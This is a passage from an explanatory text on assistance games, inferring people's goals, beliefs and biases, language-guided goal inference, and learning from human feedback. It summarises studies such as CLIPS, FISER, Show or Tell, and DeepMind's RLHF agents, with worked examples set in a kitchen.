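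Participants were particularly impressed by how the AssistanceZero helper responded to corrections. In one case, it built the walls too tall. When the person broke one of the extra blocks, the helper inferred the correct height and removed the others. Nobody had programmed this response. Houses in the training set usually have walls of even height, so a broken block at the top of one wall is evidence that the blocks beside it are also too high. A correction is also easier to interpret than most actions, because the person has deliberately undone something specific.

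The study tested whether the helper could infer the goal of the task, which was to put particular blocks in particular places. The blueprint fixed that goal in advance, so the participants did not have to decide what they wanted, and the helper did not have to work out why anyone would want that house.

### When the person is wrong about the world

A model can predict people's actions well and still misinterpret the reasons for them. For example, a driver who thinks an icy road is dry may brake as she would on a dry road and skid into a ditch, though she did not want to end up there.

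Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, model such a person as Boltzmann-rational within her own picture of the world. The value of an action a in state s is

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

where the sum runs over possible next states s′ and V(s′) is the value of continuing from there. Most methods take T from the real environment. Reddy and colleagues use the probabilities that the person believes in, which the helper has to learn.

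The helper learns a person's beliefs from tasks where it already knows the goal. If a player keeps crashing while trying to land a spacecraft on a marked site, the helper looks for beliefs about thrust and gravity that would have made her moves sensible. One task isn't enough, because the belief that every button leads straight to the target would explain anything she did. The helper therefore watches her attempt several tasks with different targets. It can then use the beliefs it has learned to infer her intentions in a new task.

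In a simulated grid, standard inverse reinforcement learning inferred the wrong rewards for a person with false beliefs, but recovered her rewards accurately when it also learned her beliefs. Twelve people then played Lunar Lander with nine possible landing sites. Unassisted, they flew as though gravity were weaker than it was and often crashed. The method inferred that their moves made more sense for a slower version of the game. After that, whenever a player pressed a button, the helper inferred where she expected to go and fired the thrusters that would take her there.

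With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. Their agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. Nobody can check the players' beliefs directly, so Reddy and colleagues take the improvement as a sign that the helper learned them accurately. However, the help also reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which might make it easier to land whatever the player believes. The helper inferred only where the player wanted the craft to be at the next moment, which is close to predicting the player's next action.

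### Can a helper learn a person's biases?

People make mistakes because they hold false beliefs, but also because they give in to temptation, look only a short way ahead and misjudge risks. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who allows two weeks to write a paper, starts a month early and still misses the deadline. A helper that assumes rational choice can't tell whether she misjudged the work or wanted to finish late. If it assumes the wrong bias, it may conclude that she enjoys writing all night and delete her draft so that she can do it again.

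Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a helper cannot learn both a person's biases and her goals from her behaviour without further assumptions. Shah and colleagues therefore assume that she plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also assume either that the helper knows her goals in some of the tasks, or that she is nearly rational, which the helper takes as a starting point and then adjusts. A neural network learns how she turns goals into actions, and the helper then searches for the rewards that would make the network reproduce what she did.

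The tests used simulated people in small mazes. The score is the share of the maximum reward that a robot could collect by planning with the rewards it had inferred. With the same network throughout, assuming that people are perfectly rational scored 67% on average, and assuming Boltzmann-rationality scored 80%. Learning people's biases scored 90% when some goals were known and about 86% when none were. Without the initial assumption of near-rationality, the score was below 3%.

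But a neural network only approximates planning. The next table compares the version that knew some goals with an exact planner that made no attempt to learn biases:

| Simulated person | Exact planner | Learned biases |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 98% | 87% |
| Overconfident | 98% | 82% |
| Gives in to nearby temptations | 96% | 91% |
| Overconfident, with random slips | 9% | 79% |
| Gives in to temptations, with random slips | 48% | 99% |

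Shah and colleagues conclude that the harm from approximate planning outweighs the benefit of learning people's biases. Their results support this for simulated people who are biased but consistent. If such a person eventually reaches the best spot in the maze, a helper can find that spot without understanding her detours. But when the simulated people also made random slips, as real people do, learning the biases did better in five cases out of six. The comparison is incomplete, though, because it has no exact planner that allows for slips. It also involved no real people, whose biases may change from one task to another.

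A person's bias can even help the helper infer her preferences, if the helper knows about it. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with two rewards near a dangerous hole. A rational person stays away regardless of which reward she prefers, so her behaviour doesn't reveal her preference, whereas an optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the one she values more.

### How much a small error matters

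No human model will ever be perfect, so a helper's designer needs to know whether a nearly correct model leads to nearly correct conclusions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that it often doesn't, since very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred rewards. They call a human model *ε-robust* to a particular kind of error if the inferred reward function is never further than ε from the true one despite that error, and they work out exactly which errors a model can tolerate.

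For example, suppose the woman takes a blue bowl rather than a white one 50.1% of the time. With β = 1, the Boltzmann rule implies that the blue bowl is worth 0.004 more to her. If the robot's model of her habits is slightly off, it may treat her behaviour as equivalent to choosing blue 49.9% of the time and infer the opposite preference, that the blue bowl is worth 0.004 less.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They also show that small errors in the human model, if chosen maliciously, can produce arbitrarily large errors in the inferred rewards. But under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the rewards grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. Halving the model's error would then halve the worst-case error in the rewards, so improving human models would be worth the effort.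 They tested their theory on control tasks with simulated and human data.

Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward function fits the data best, which is usually false. They add that another assumption, a mathematical condition called strong log-concavity, is hard to interpret, and nobody has shown that it normally holds.

The two papers also measure mistakes differently. Hong and colleagues compare the numbers in the two reward functions, which are nearly identical for the bowls. Skalse and Abate ignore the size of the rewards and compare how the two functions rank the available policies. Their measure runs from 0 for identical rankings to 1, and the two reward functions for the bowls score 1.

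Which measure is more useful depends on why she chooses the bowls almost equally often. If she barely cares, giving her the wrong one does no harm, and the optimistic measure makes sense. But she may care a great deal and grab bowls without looking, in which case the robot has inferred the opposite of what she strongly prefers. Her choices alone can't show which is true. A robot could reasonably act on a weak preference when the worst it can do is hand her the wrong bowl, but it should find out more before throwing anything away.

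The helper can also be wrong about which options the person had, for example by assuming she could reach the top shelf. Skalse and Abate cite earlier work by Rachel Freedman and colleagues showing that such mistakes can be catastrophic.

### Goals that are not on the list

An accurate model of how people pursue their goals is no use if the person's actual goal is missing from the robot's list of possible goals, as it was when the robot considered only dinners and the woman was packing to move house. Keeping track of uncertainty doesn't prevent this mistake, because the robot is uncertain only about which listed goal is correct.

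Bobu and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, propose that the robot should also estimate how well its whole list of possible goals can explain what the person does. If even the best goal on the list explains her actions poorly, the robot should have less confidence in what it infers from them. They showed this on a robot arm with seven joints, using both demonstrations and corrections in which a person pushed the arm.

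In the packing example, the tiny products in Bayes' rule would give the robot a reason to stop laying places, but it couldn't infer from them that she is moving house. The fit could be poor because she has an unlisted goal or because she is just acting carelessly.

Another option is to extend the list of goals to cover every possibility. AssistanceZero predicts each cell of the house separately, so it can represent any arrangement of blocks, including houses unlike those it trained on. This works because every goal in the game is an arrangement of blocks. Nobody has a comparable way to represent everything a person might want from an evening at home.

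### Goals that change

All of these methods assume that the person's goal stays the same, at least for a while. Suppose she collects either red or blue blocks, and each block she takes is nine times as likely to be the colour she wants as the other colour. After ten red blocks, a helper that assumes she never changes her mind would need to see ten blue ones to consider the two goals equally likely. A helper that allows a 2% chance that her goal changes before each block would favour blue after two.

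*ColorGrid* (2025) tests whether a helper can learn to follow such changes. A leader and a follower, both programs, move around a 32-by-32 grid containing blocks of three colours. Both players gain a point when either collects a block of one colour, and lose a point when either collects a block of the other two. The valuable colour changes about every 48 steps on average, and only the leader knows which colour it is. The follower has to infer this part of the goal from what the leader collects.

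Under these rules, a block chosen at random loses a third of a point on average. A follower trained with a version of PPO learned to avoid all blocks, much like the PPO helper that built nothing in Minecraft. When the researchers raised the reward for the right colour to 4 points, random blocks gained points on average and the follower collected every colour. It learned to favour the right colour only when the reward was 2 points, which made random blocks average zero, and it still made mistakes. A hand-written follower that went for the last colour the leader had collected did much better than any of the trained ones. The researchers did only one training run for each reward setting.

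The trained follower scored about the same whether the goal never changed or changed very often, so the changing goal was not the main problem. The researchers suggest that rare rewards are part of the difficulty. The leader's goal also changed at random, whereas a real person usually has a reason to change goals, such as learning that a guest has cancelled. A real person could tell the helper that reason, but ColorGrid deliberately has no channel for messages. Its designers point out that in surgery or elder care, a person may have no time to describe a new goal.

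## Instructions, questions and conversation

Unlike the leader in ColorGrid, the woman in the kitchen can talk to her helper, so she can tell it things that are difficult or impossible to show with plates alone. She can name a goal she hasn't started on, such as serving soup first, give a reason, or forbid something. If she never touches the top shelf, the robot can't tell whether she is protecting the china or has no use for it tonight, but she can settle the question by saying "leave those alone, they were my grandmother's." She can also correct a wrong guess, or add a goal missing from the robot's list by saying "I'm moving house."

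People rarely say everything a listener needs. In *Infer Human's Intentions Before Following Natural Language Instructions*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe someone tidying a room who asks a robot, "Could you pass that from the sofa?" Her words don't identify the object, but she has just put several books into a box one by one, and there is another book on the sofa. She can be vague because of their *common ground*, which is what she and her listener both know or can see and each expects the other to take into account.

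### How CLIPS combines words and actions

Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, extended inverse planning to cover speech. Their system, CLIPS, assumes that a person's actions and words both come from a plan she has made for herself and the helper:

1. The person has a goal. CLIPS starts by treating every goal on its list as equally likely.
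2. She works out a joint plan, which covers the helper's actions as well as her own. CLIPS assumes that this plan is Boltzmann-rational.
3. She carries out her part and expects the helper to do the rest.
4. At any step, she may also speak. She picks a few important actions from the plan, such as handing over a key, and turns them into a short request.
5. For each possible plan, a language model estimates how likely someone who had those actions in mind would be to use the words that the helper heard.
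6. Bayes' rule combines this with the likelihood of her actions.
7. The helper takes the action with the lowest expected cost across all the goals that remain possible.

For a goal g, a plan π, actions a and words u, the calculation in step 6 is:

P(g, π | a, u) ∝ P(g) × P(π | g) × P(a | π) × P(u | π)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the results still have to be normalized. P(u | π) adds up the probability of the words over every request the plan could have led to.

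Suppose the woman takes down a third plate and says, "Could you get the forks?" The following likelihoods are invented, and the three goals start out equally probable.

| Goal | Takes a third plate | Asks for forks | Estimate from action only | Estimate from words only | Estimate from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner for two | 0.05 | 0.30 | 4% | 48% | 7% |
| Dinner for three | 0.60 | 0.30 | 48% | 48% | 85% |
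| Packing to move | 0.60 | 0.03 | 48% | 5% | 8% |

The plate almost rules out dinner for two, and her request does the same for packing. Together they leave one likely goal, so the robot can fetch three forks even though she never mentioned a number. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use nearly the same example, in which a person puts three plates on a table and asks for "the forks and knives".

CLIPS updates its estimate of a person's goal only on what the person does and says. An earlier version of the model, in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023), also used the robot's actions as evidence, which is reasonable for an outside observer. But if the robot itself reasons this way, it may notice that it has been standing still and conclude that the person must have a goal that needs no help.

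### How well it works

In the 2023 study, 120 people watched 20 animated scenes in which a human and a robot fetched one of four coloured gems from a maze of locked doors. Half the participants also read an instruction from the human. The model's estimates of the goal correlated at 0.96 with participants' judgments. Both the model and the participants identified the correct goal sooner with the instruction.

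Zhi-Xuan and colleagues then had CLIPS help as well as guess, on 30 problems in a similar maze and 25 in a simulated household, where goals included laying a table or getting out ingredients. The table gives plan length relative to CLIPS, so 1.26 means the pair needed 26% more steps than with CLIPS.

| Evidence used | Maze: probability given to the true goal | Maze: plan length | Household: probability given to the true goal | Household: plan length |
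|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words and actions (CLIPS) | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 1.26 | 0.37 | 1.33 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 1.68 | 0.25 | 1.30 |

In the maze, actions alone were little better than a blind guess among the four gems, which would give the true goal a probability of 0.25. The researchers varied how much the words and the actions each revealed, so how much each helped depends partly on the problems they chose. Helpers that followed the instruction literally, without considering the goal, needed about 50% more steps than CLIPS.

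Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also showed maze problems to 100 people, who marked the gems the human might want and chose how the robot should help. CLIPS's estimates of the goal correlated at 0.93 with the average human judgment, and its choices of how to help correlated at 0.96. The typical participant's answers correlated with the average at 0.85 and 0.87. The correlations for GPT-4V, an early language model that could read images, were only 0.10 and 0.11, though it was given a still picture while people watched an animation.

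In two of the maze problems, the calculation lets CLIPS act on an incomplete request. In one, the human asks for a red key, but the gem she seems to want is behind two red doors, so CLIPS fetches two keys. In the other, she asks the robot to unlock a red door when there are two, and her goal is still unclear. CLIPS opens the one that leads to both of the gems she might want.

In every test, a program stood in for the person receiving help, and its goals were tasks from a list of 4 to 12. CLIPS checks every goal on its list, which becomes impractical when the list is long.

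### "Could you pass that from the sofa?"

HandMeThat, the benchmark that Wan and colleagues used, has many more goals and objects. A simulated person does part of a chore in a household described in text, then stops and asks the robot for something. There are four levels of difficulty:

- **Level 1:** the request is clear and the robot only has to carry it out.
- **Level 2:** the robot can work out the request from what the person has been doing.
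- **Level 3:** it also has to consider why she chose those words. If there are books all over the room but only one coat, and she could use either, "that from the sofa" probably means the book. She could have asked for the coat by name.
- **Level 4:** several objects would serve her goal, such as any fruit for a picnic, and nothing in the scene shows which one she wants.

The paper's method, FISER, makes a model write down what the person is asking for before it chooses actions. Wan and colleagues applied it to GPT-4 Turbo through the model's instructions, and to a small network they trained from scratch on the benchmark. The table shows the percentage of requests each model fulfilled.

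| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 80 | 40 | 30 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, with advice about the task | 82 | 25 | 13 | 9 |
| The same, inferring the request first | 80 | 36 | 18 | 17 |
| Small network | 78 | 55 | 36 | 38 |
| The same, inferring the request first | 89 | 74 | 52 | 43 |

Inferring the request first helped both models whenever the wording was ambiguous. In another version, the small network also inferred the purpose behind the request, such as getting all the books into the box. This raised its score to 51% on level 4 but lowered it to 72% on level 1, perhaps because a clear request can be followed without inferring its purpose.

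The tiny network had trained on the habits of the program that generated the requests, and the human participants had not, so its results do not show that it understands people better than people do. Fetching a radish for someone making soup counted as an error for GPT-4 Turbo because the program's soups never contain radishes, though a real cook might have wanted one. The GPT-4 Turbo scores also date from 2024 and are weak evidence about current models. The gain from inferring the request first is a more lasting result, since it appeared in two very different systems.

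### Showing and telling

If the woman wants the robot to learn which plates are for everyday use, she can explain the rule or let it watch her choose. *Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020) compared the two methods in a two-player game. The learner had eight seconds to steer a character around a screen and collect coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points. Only the teacher could see the values, which depended on colour and shape. After each of ten rounds, the teacher either sent the learner messages or replayed the round while the learner watched.

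Half the teachers also saw the colours and shapes. The rest saw only the value of each object, so they didn't know what the learner was looking at. These are the average final scores of the 164 pairs:

| | Teacher sees colours and shapes | Teacher sees only values |
|---|---|---|
| Telling | 100 | 59 |
| Showing | 98 | 105 |

People who played without a teacher also averaged 59, so explanations from a teacher who couldn't see the colours did not raise the average score. Teachers who could see the colours wrote general rules, such as that pink was worth a lot. The others had to write things like "top left corner is the best", which didn't help in the next round, when the objects were somewhere else. Showing worked equally well whether or not the teacher could see the colours, because the teacher only had to collect good objects and the learner could see what they had in common.

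In a follow-up also called *Show or tell?*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) used eight kinds of object and varied the difficulty of the rule. The simplest rule depended on one feature, such as colour, and the hardest combined three. Among 208 pairs, learners who received explanations could later identify more of the good objects than those who watched demonstrations, and their advantage grew as the rule became more complex. Learners who watched demonstrations tended to settle on a rule that was too simple. For example, a learner who sees a teacher collect mostly triangles may conclude that triangles are good. A second experiment with 284 pairs confirmed that hiding the features from the teacher made explanations much less effective but did not have this effect on demonstrations. *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023) reports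 a similar pattern in artificial agents, with demonstrations working better for easy tasks and language for harder ones.

The teachers who gave demonstrations mostly didn't design them as lessons. In the second experiment, 75% of their demonstrations simply earned the highest possible score, whereas the teachers in Ho's grid experiment had walked in loops to convey information.

In the experiments by Sumers and colleagues, the teachers and learners were all real people, and the teachers conveyed part of a task goal: which objects were worth having. A robot is more likely than a human learner to see the world differently from its teacher. If its camera can't distinguish the gold rim on the heirloom plates, telling it to "only use the ones without the rim" will not help, and the teacher would do better to take down the right plates herself.

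### When a question is worth asking

The robot can also ask. A question is an action like any other, but it uses up some of the woman's time and attention. *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science*, a review, credits Shah and colleagues with the observation that a helper which learns and acts under one policy can weigh how a question would affect what it learns. The standard way to do this is to calculate the *value of information*:

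value of asking = Σ P(answer) × (best expected result after that answer) − (best expected result now)

The sum runs over the possible answers. The robot should ask if the value is greater than the cost of the question.

Suppose laying the right number of places saves the woman 60 seconds, laying the wrong number wastes 40, and answering a question takes her 15. Before she takes the third plate, the robot puts the probability of two diners at 60%. If it lays two places without asking, it saves her 0.6 × 60 − 0.4 × 40 = 20 seconds on average. If it asks first, it will always lay the right number and save her 60. Asking raises the average saving by 40 seconds and her answer takes only 15, so the robot should ask.

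After the third plate, the robot estimates an 89% probability that there will be three diners. The answer to its question would now save only 11 seconds on average, so the robot should continue without asking.

| Decision | Best result without asking | Result with an answer | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of places, before the third plate | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| Number of places, after the third plate | 49 | 60 | 11 |
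| Moving the china, 89% sure that she won't mind | 0 | 53 | 53 |

In the last row, the robot could save her 60 seconds by moving her grandmother's china out of the way, but if she minds, the harm is equivalent to losing 2,000 seconds. Without an answer, it should leave the china where it is. The robot is exactly as confident as in the row above, but here it should ask because a mistake would be much worse.

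The first two rows also show that waiting can replace asking. If the robot expects her to reach for another plate in a few seconds, it may learn the answer without interrupting her. The calculation assumes that she answers truthfully and that the robot understands her. If either is in doubt, a question is worth less.

CLIPS never asks questions. It chooses each action as if it were about to learn the true goal anyway, a common shortcut that makes planning easier but gives questions no value. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues left clarifying questions for future work.

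### Helpers that have to ask

In *UserBench* (2025), a simulated user wants to book a trip but at first gives only basic details, such as needing a flight and a hotel, so the agent needs to ask questions. The user reveals a preference when the agent asks about something relevant, but only indirectly, so the agent also has to interpret the answer. After a fixed number of turns without progress, the user volunteers a preference at random. An agent can therefore learn some preferences by failing to make progress, so a good final booking doesn't by itself prove that the agent asked good questions.

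Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Strangers to Assistants*, moved the problem into a simulated home. GPT-4o plays a user with hidden traits, such as being very thirsty or having no sweet tooth. Based on these traits, it chooses two or four items, either from a list of ten for an afternoon snack or from a list of eight for the dinner table. The researchers instructed it to start by giving hints, such as "I want something sweet and crunchy", instead of naming the items, and to confirm the helper's correct guesses. The helper meets the same user three times, and the user becomes less willing to talk each time.

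The helper, FAMER, also runs on GPT-4o. It records which items the user has confirmed, infers the traits behind them, and checks the information it already has before asking a specific question, such as whether the user wants a cupcake. Each correct item earns an equal share of 1 point, and each wrong item loses half a share. FAMER scored 1.0 in nearly every episode.

CoELA, another helper that could talk, came second. In one episode, the hint "crunchy or refreshing" referred to chips and juice, but CoELA fetched an apple. It also kept bringing up items it had already delivered. Two helpers that couldn't talk did worst and improved only slowly over the three meetings. When Wang and colleagues removed either FAMER's inference about desires or its check before asking, FAMER scored noticeably lower.

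FAMER's near-perfect score is less impressive than it sounds. The helper knew the full list of items and how many the user wanted, so the easier snack task had only 45 possible answers. GPT-4o also played both the user and the helper, and two copies of it may agree on what counts as "refreshing" more often than a person and a robot would. The traits are the user's reasons for choosing each item, so they are a small step towards the user's wider purpose, but the score counted only the items.

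### Goals written as sentences

All the helpers so far choose from goals a designer has listed, but people in conversation easily raise goals outside any list. In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, first released as *Open-Universe Assistance Games*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) replace the assistance game's single hidden parameter θ with a set of goals written in ordinary language, which can grow, shrink and change as the person talks. Someone might begin with "buy cake ingredients", narrow this to "vanilla cake for 12", and add "no dairy" when the helper asks about allergies. The reward is the number of current goals the helper has satisfied.

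Nobody can solve such a game exactly, because the number of possible sentences is unlimited. Ma and colleagues offer an approximate method called GOOD and claim no guarantees for it. After each exchange, a language model proposes new sets of goals and drops sets that no longer fit. It then judges which set in each pair is more likely given the conversation. The winner gets two winning points and the loser gets two losing points, while a tie gives both sets one point of the same kind. A set with 6 winning and 2 losing points has an estimated win rate of 6/8, or 75%. The helper acts on sets with a high and reasonably certain win rate, and can ask about the others.

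Ma and colleagues tested the ranking method separately on 30 multiple-choice questions. When the correct answer was among 20 candidates, comparing pairs of candidates found it every time, while asking GPT-5.4-mini directly for the most likely candidate found it 59% of the time. But when a model had to generate the candidates, comparing pairs succeeded only 33% of the time, slightly below the 37% that GPT-5.4-mini achieved by answering the question directly. The difficulty was therefore in generating the correct answer rather than recognizing it. These questions weren't about what people want, but MindZero's results in the household hinted at the same difference.

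The main tests covered grocery shopping, a household robot and programming. In each, at least one version of GOOD matched or beat helpers that kept no list of goals, at a somewhat higher cost per exchange. This is modest evidence, because the successful version could differ between settings. GOOD also scored far higher for interpretability, but the scoring penalized any system that didn't display its goals, so the other helpers had little chance of scoring well.

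Language models played the users in these tests, following written profiles, and other language models graded the results. In a small check, human graders ranked the methods in much the same order, with correlations of 0.99 for shopping and 0.85 for the robot. This supports the grading, but the users were still synthetic, and their profiles set out what they wanted before the conversation began.

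### What people leave out

Real people leave out whatever they think is obvious. The woman will not tell the robot to use clean plates or to avoid stepping on the cat. She may also not think to mention the china, because everyone in her family knows about it.

Questions don't fully solve this problem, because the robot has to think of them. If it has never considered that a plate might have sentimental value, it gives no weight to the possibility that she will mind, and the formula puts the value of asking at zero. The worst misunderstandings may therefore be the ones a helper sees no reason to ask about. A language model trained on plenty of text about heirlooms could raise the possibility, though the multiple-choice test suggests that coming up with the right candidate can be much harder than choosing it from a list.

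She may also have no answer to give. Ma and colleagues cite the psychologist Paul Slovic, who argued that people often construct their preferences when someone asks about them. If the robot asks whether she would like candles, she may decide on the spot that she would, so the question helps create the preference it was meant to discover. Wang and colleagues' simulated user has a precise list but gives vague hints because it was told to hide the list. When a real person says she wants the table to look "nice", she may have no such list. She might struggle to describe a nice table, but if the robot lays one, she can probably tell at a glance whether it will do.

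## Human feedback and reward models

If the woman can't describe a nice table but knows one when she sees it, the robot can lay the table and learn from whether she likes it. But she would soon tire of judging every attempt. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), researchers therefore usually collect many human judgments in advance and use them to train a *reward model*, a network that predicts how good people will find an agent's behaviour. The agent then practises until it scores well on the reward model.

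Human judgments can give a robot information that it may not get from acting alongside someone. If the woman says nothing about the forks the robot has laid, she may approve of them or she may not have looked. A rater has to look at the forks to judge them. Between 2020 and 2022, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tested how much such judgments help in a series of experiments in which people and agents shared a simulated house.

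### Imitation first

Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2020), in *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, built a virtual room full of toys and furniture for two players. The *setter* receives a prompt, such as to ask the other player to lift something, then looks around and makes up a specific instruction for the *solver* to carry out. The researchers recorded 610,608 episodes between pairs of people, about two years of play, and trained agents to take either role.

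Training began with imitation because human feedback is almost useless for an untrained agent. If the agent succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a rater has to watch about 1,000 of them to find one success.

Raters who watched recordings judged that an agent that only copied people's actions succeeded as a solver in 20% of episodes. The best agent reached 57%. It had extra training in matching words to what it saw, and it also learned from a second network, a *discriminator*, which was trained to distinguish the agent's behaviour from a person's. The agent earned a reward when the discriminator classified its behaviour as human. This is close to inverse reinforcement learning, because the discriminator serves as a reward function learned from what people do. With live people as setters, the same agent succeeded 59% of the time, while human solvers succeeded more than 90%.

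The agents that learned from the discriminator were better at the tasks than the agents that only imitated, but worse at predicting people's next actions. Similarly, the Minecraft study found that the human model that best predicted single actions was not the best one to practise with.

Judging an episode by its outcome doesn't show whether the solver understood what the setter had in mind. In one episode between two people, the setter asked for "the object next to the magenta table", presumably meaning a red toy aeroplane. The solver lifted a blue keyboard that was also near the table, but the episode still counted as a success.

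A follow-up from the same team, *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), used a house with several rooms and nearly three years of recorded play. Its agent succeeded in just over 70% of live interactions, which was 75% of the human success rate. It could learn a new verb, "to clear" a surface, from about an hour of demonstrations. But the researchers noted that intentions and goals are hidden in every recording of human behaviour, and it was unclear whether existing methods could interpret them.

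### Marking progress and error

DeepMind's *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022) explains that imitation treats every moment of a recording as equally important. But when someone fetches a toy duck, which duck they pick up matters much more than most of the walking.

*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) asked raters to watch recordings and click when the solver made progress or a mistake. If the setter's instruction was to put the orange duck on the bedroom shelf, picking up the duck and entering the bedroom both deserved a positive mark. Picking up a different object or knocking over other things in the room deserved a negative one. The marks for knocking things over record a small part of the setter's wider purpose that the instruction leaves out.

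Raters made 5.1 million marks on 364,690 episodes. Some of these episodes were between two people, and in others a second person took control whenever the agent was failing.

RLHF more often asks people to compare two responses to the same request. That is easy with text, because a language model can answer the same prompt twice. Two five-minute episodes in different houses, with different tasks, are much harder to compare. The team instead compared different moments of the same episode. Their reward model gives a score U(t) to everything that has happened up to time t. For two times t₁ and t₂, with t₁ earlier, the training loss is:

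loss = −log σ(U(t₂) − U(t₁)) if all the marks in between are positive

loss = −log σ(U(t₁) − U(t₂)) if all the marks in between are negative

The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns a difference in scores into a probability. Across a positive mark, the loss is 0.13 if the score rises from 1 to 3 and 2.13 if it falls from 3 to 1, so training pushes the model towards scores that rise across positive marks and fall across negative ones. When there are no marks between two moments, a separate term penalizes any change in the score. The team skipped pairs of moments with both kinds of mark between them.

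The model also has to learn that the same action can be right for one instruction and wrong for another. The team therefore took a third of the training episodes, swapped in an instruction or a solver's reply from another episode, and treated the result as a failure.

The agent's reward at each step is the change in score, U(t + 1) − U(t). Over an episode, these rewards add up to the final score minus the initial one. Repeatedly picking up and dropping the duck therefore adds no net reward if each drop lowers the score by as much as each pick-up raises it.

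The agents practised in copies of the recorded houses while the setter's recorded words and movements played back. This saved a great deal of human time, but the setter could not react to what the agents did.

### What the feedback added

People then played live five-minute sessions with the new agent, giving it 3.5 instructions on average, and judged each result themselves. It succeeded 89% of the time, which is about 93% of human solvers' success rate. It did significantly better than an agent trained only by imitation and finished sooner. The improvement was larger for movement tasks than for answering questions.

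Building towers of objects shows the effect of repeated feedback. The team collected 55,000 episodes of people asking the imitation-trained agent for towers, had raters mark them, and trained a new agent. They then repeated the process with 66,000 episodes from the new agent. DeepMind gives these success rates, based on raters' verdicts on recorded attempts:

| Solver | Successful towers |
|---|---|
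| Agent trained by imitation | 28% |
| Agent after one round of feedback | 57% |
| Agent after two rounds | 72% |
| People | 61% |

A reward model is reliable only for behaviour similar to what people have judged. As the agent improves, it starts doing things that nobody has judged, so people need to judge its new behaviour too.

Abramson and colleagues also trained agents on rewards written by programmers for six simple tasks, such as putting one object next to another. Those agents did well on the six tasks but poorly on requests that people made up. Programmers have trouble anticipating every acceptable result. In the 2021 study, for example, a scripted test of colour naming could count "cyan" or "sky blue" as wrong when the listed answer was "blue". Raters can recognize such answers as correct even if nobody listed them beforehand.

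In the live tests, the agent worked with real people who stated their task goals aloud. It had to work out what counts as "near" or as a tower, but it seldom had to infer an unstated goal. The raters were also judging recordings of other people's requests. A reward model trained on their marks can learn what people in general regard as progress, which would help a robot understand "near the window". It can't learn how many guests this woman is expecting tonight.

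The team acknowledged that the marks may also make an agent short-sighted. Suppose the woman asks for a tablecloth on a table that is already laid. The robot has to clear the table first, but if raters have usually marked removing plates as a mistake, it may be less likely to start.

### From human marks to automatic checks

The 2022 agent had only 71 million parameters, while even the small Qwen model that MindZero trained had 4 billion. Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025) builds on Gemini, a large model that can already process language and images. It plays commercial video games as a person would, by looking at the screen and using a keyboard and mouse.

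SIMA 2 first learned from recordings of people playing games, including pairs in which one person gave the other instructions. It then practised on tasks that a program could check, for example by reading the text on the screen. Human raters had a smaller role, judging attempts that no program could check, and their judgments helped calibrate reward models. In a game it had never played, SIMA 2 could also improve without human raters, because Gemini proposed tasks and scored the attempts.

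On the games it trained on, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1 and nearly as often as experienced human players, although it was still weaker at gathering resources and combat. The comparison with humans slightly favors SIMA 2, because some tasks had time limits as short as three seconds and people did better without them.

Differences in training may explain why this result differs from the 2022 finding that programmed rewards led to poor performance with people. The 2022 agents practised on only six kinds of task, whereas most of SIMA 2's tasks came from people who explored the games and suggested things to do. SIMA 2 could also draw on what Gemini had learned from human language. People still supplied the demonstrations and most of the goals, even where programs took over the judging.

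As in the earlier experiments, the instructions stated the task goal, sometimes indirectly. When a user told SIMA 2 to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", it had to infer that the user meant the red house, but not why the user wanted it to go there.

### Feedback as a choice

People give a robot feedback in many ways besides clicking on a recording. A person might push the robot's arm aside, carry a bowl of soup to show it how, or switch it off. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) showed that a robot can interpret all of these actions with one formula, because each time the person could have done something else.

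The robot needs to know which options she had and what each option would mean for its own behaviour. A *grounding function* ψ provides the second part by matching each option c to a *trajectory*, a complete course of behaviour. In the simplest version, the probability that she chooses c is:

P(c | r, C) = exp(β × r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β × r(ψ(c′)))

Here r is the reward function the robot is trying to learn, C is the set of options, and the sum runs over every option c′ in C. This is the Boltzmann rule applied to feedback. With two options and β = 1, it reduces to the function σ from the reward model's loss.

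| What she does | What she could have done | Trajectory her choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one of two routes | Picked the other | The route she picks |
| Demonstrates a route | Taken any other route | The route she takes |
| Pushes the arm | Pushed it any other way | The planned path, bent to fit the push |
| Switches the robot off | Left it running | What it has done so far, followed by standing still |
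| Gives an instruction | Given any other instruction | An average of all the routes that fit her words |

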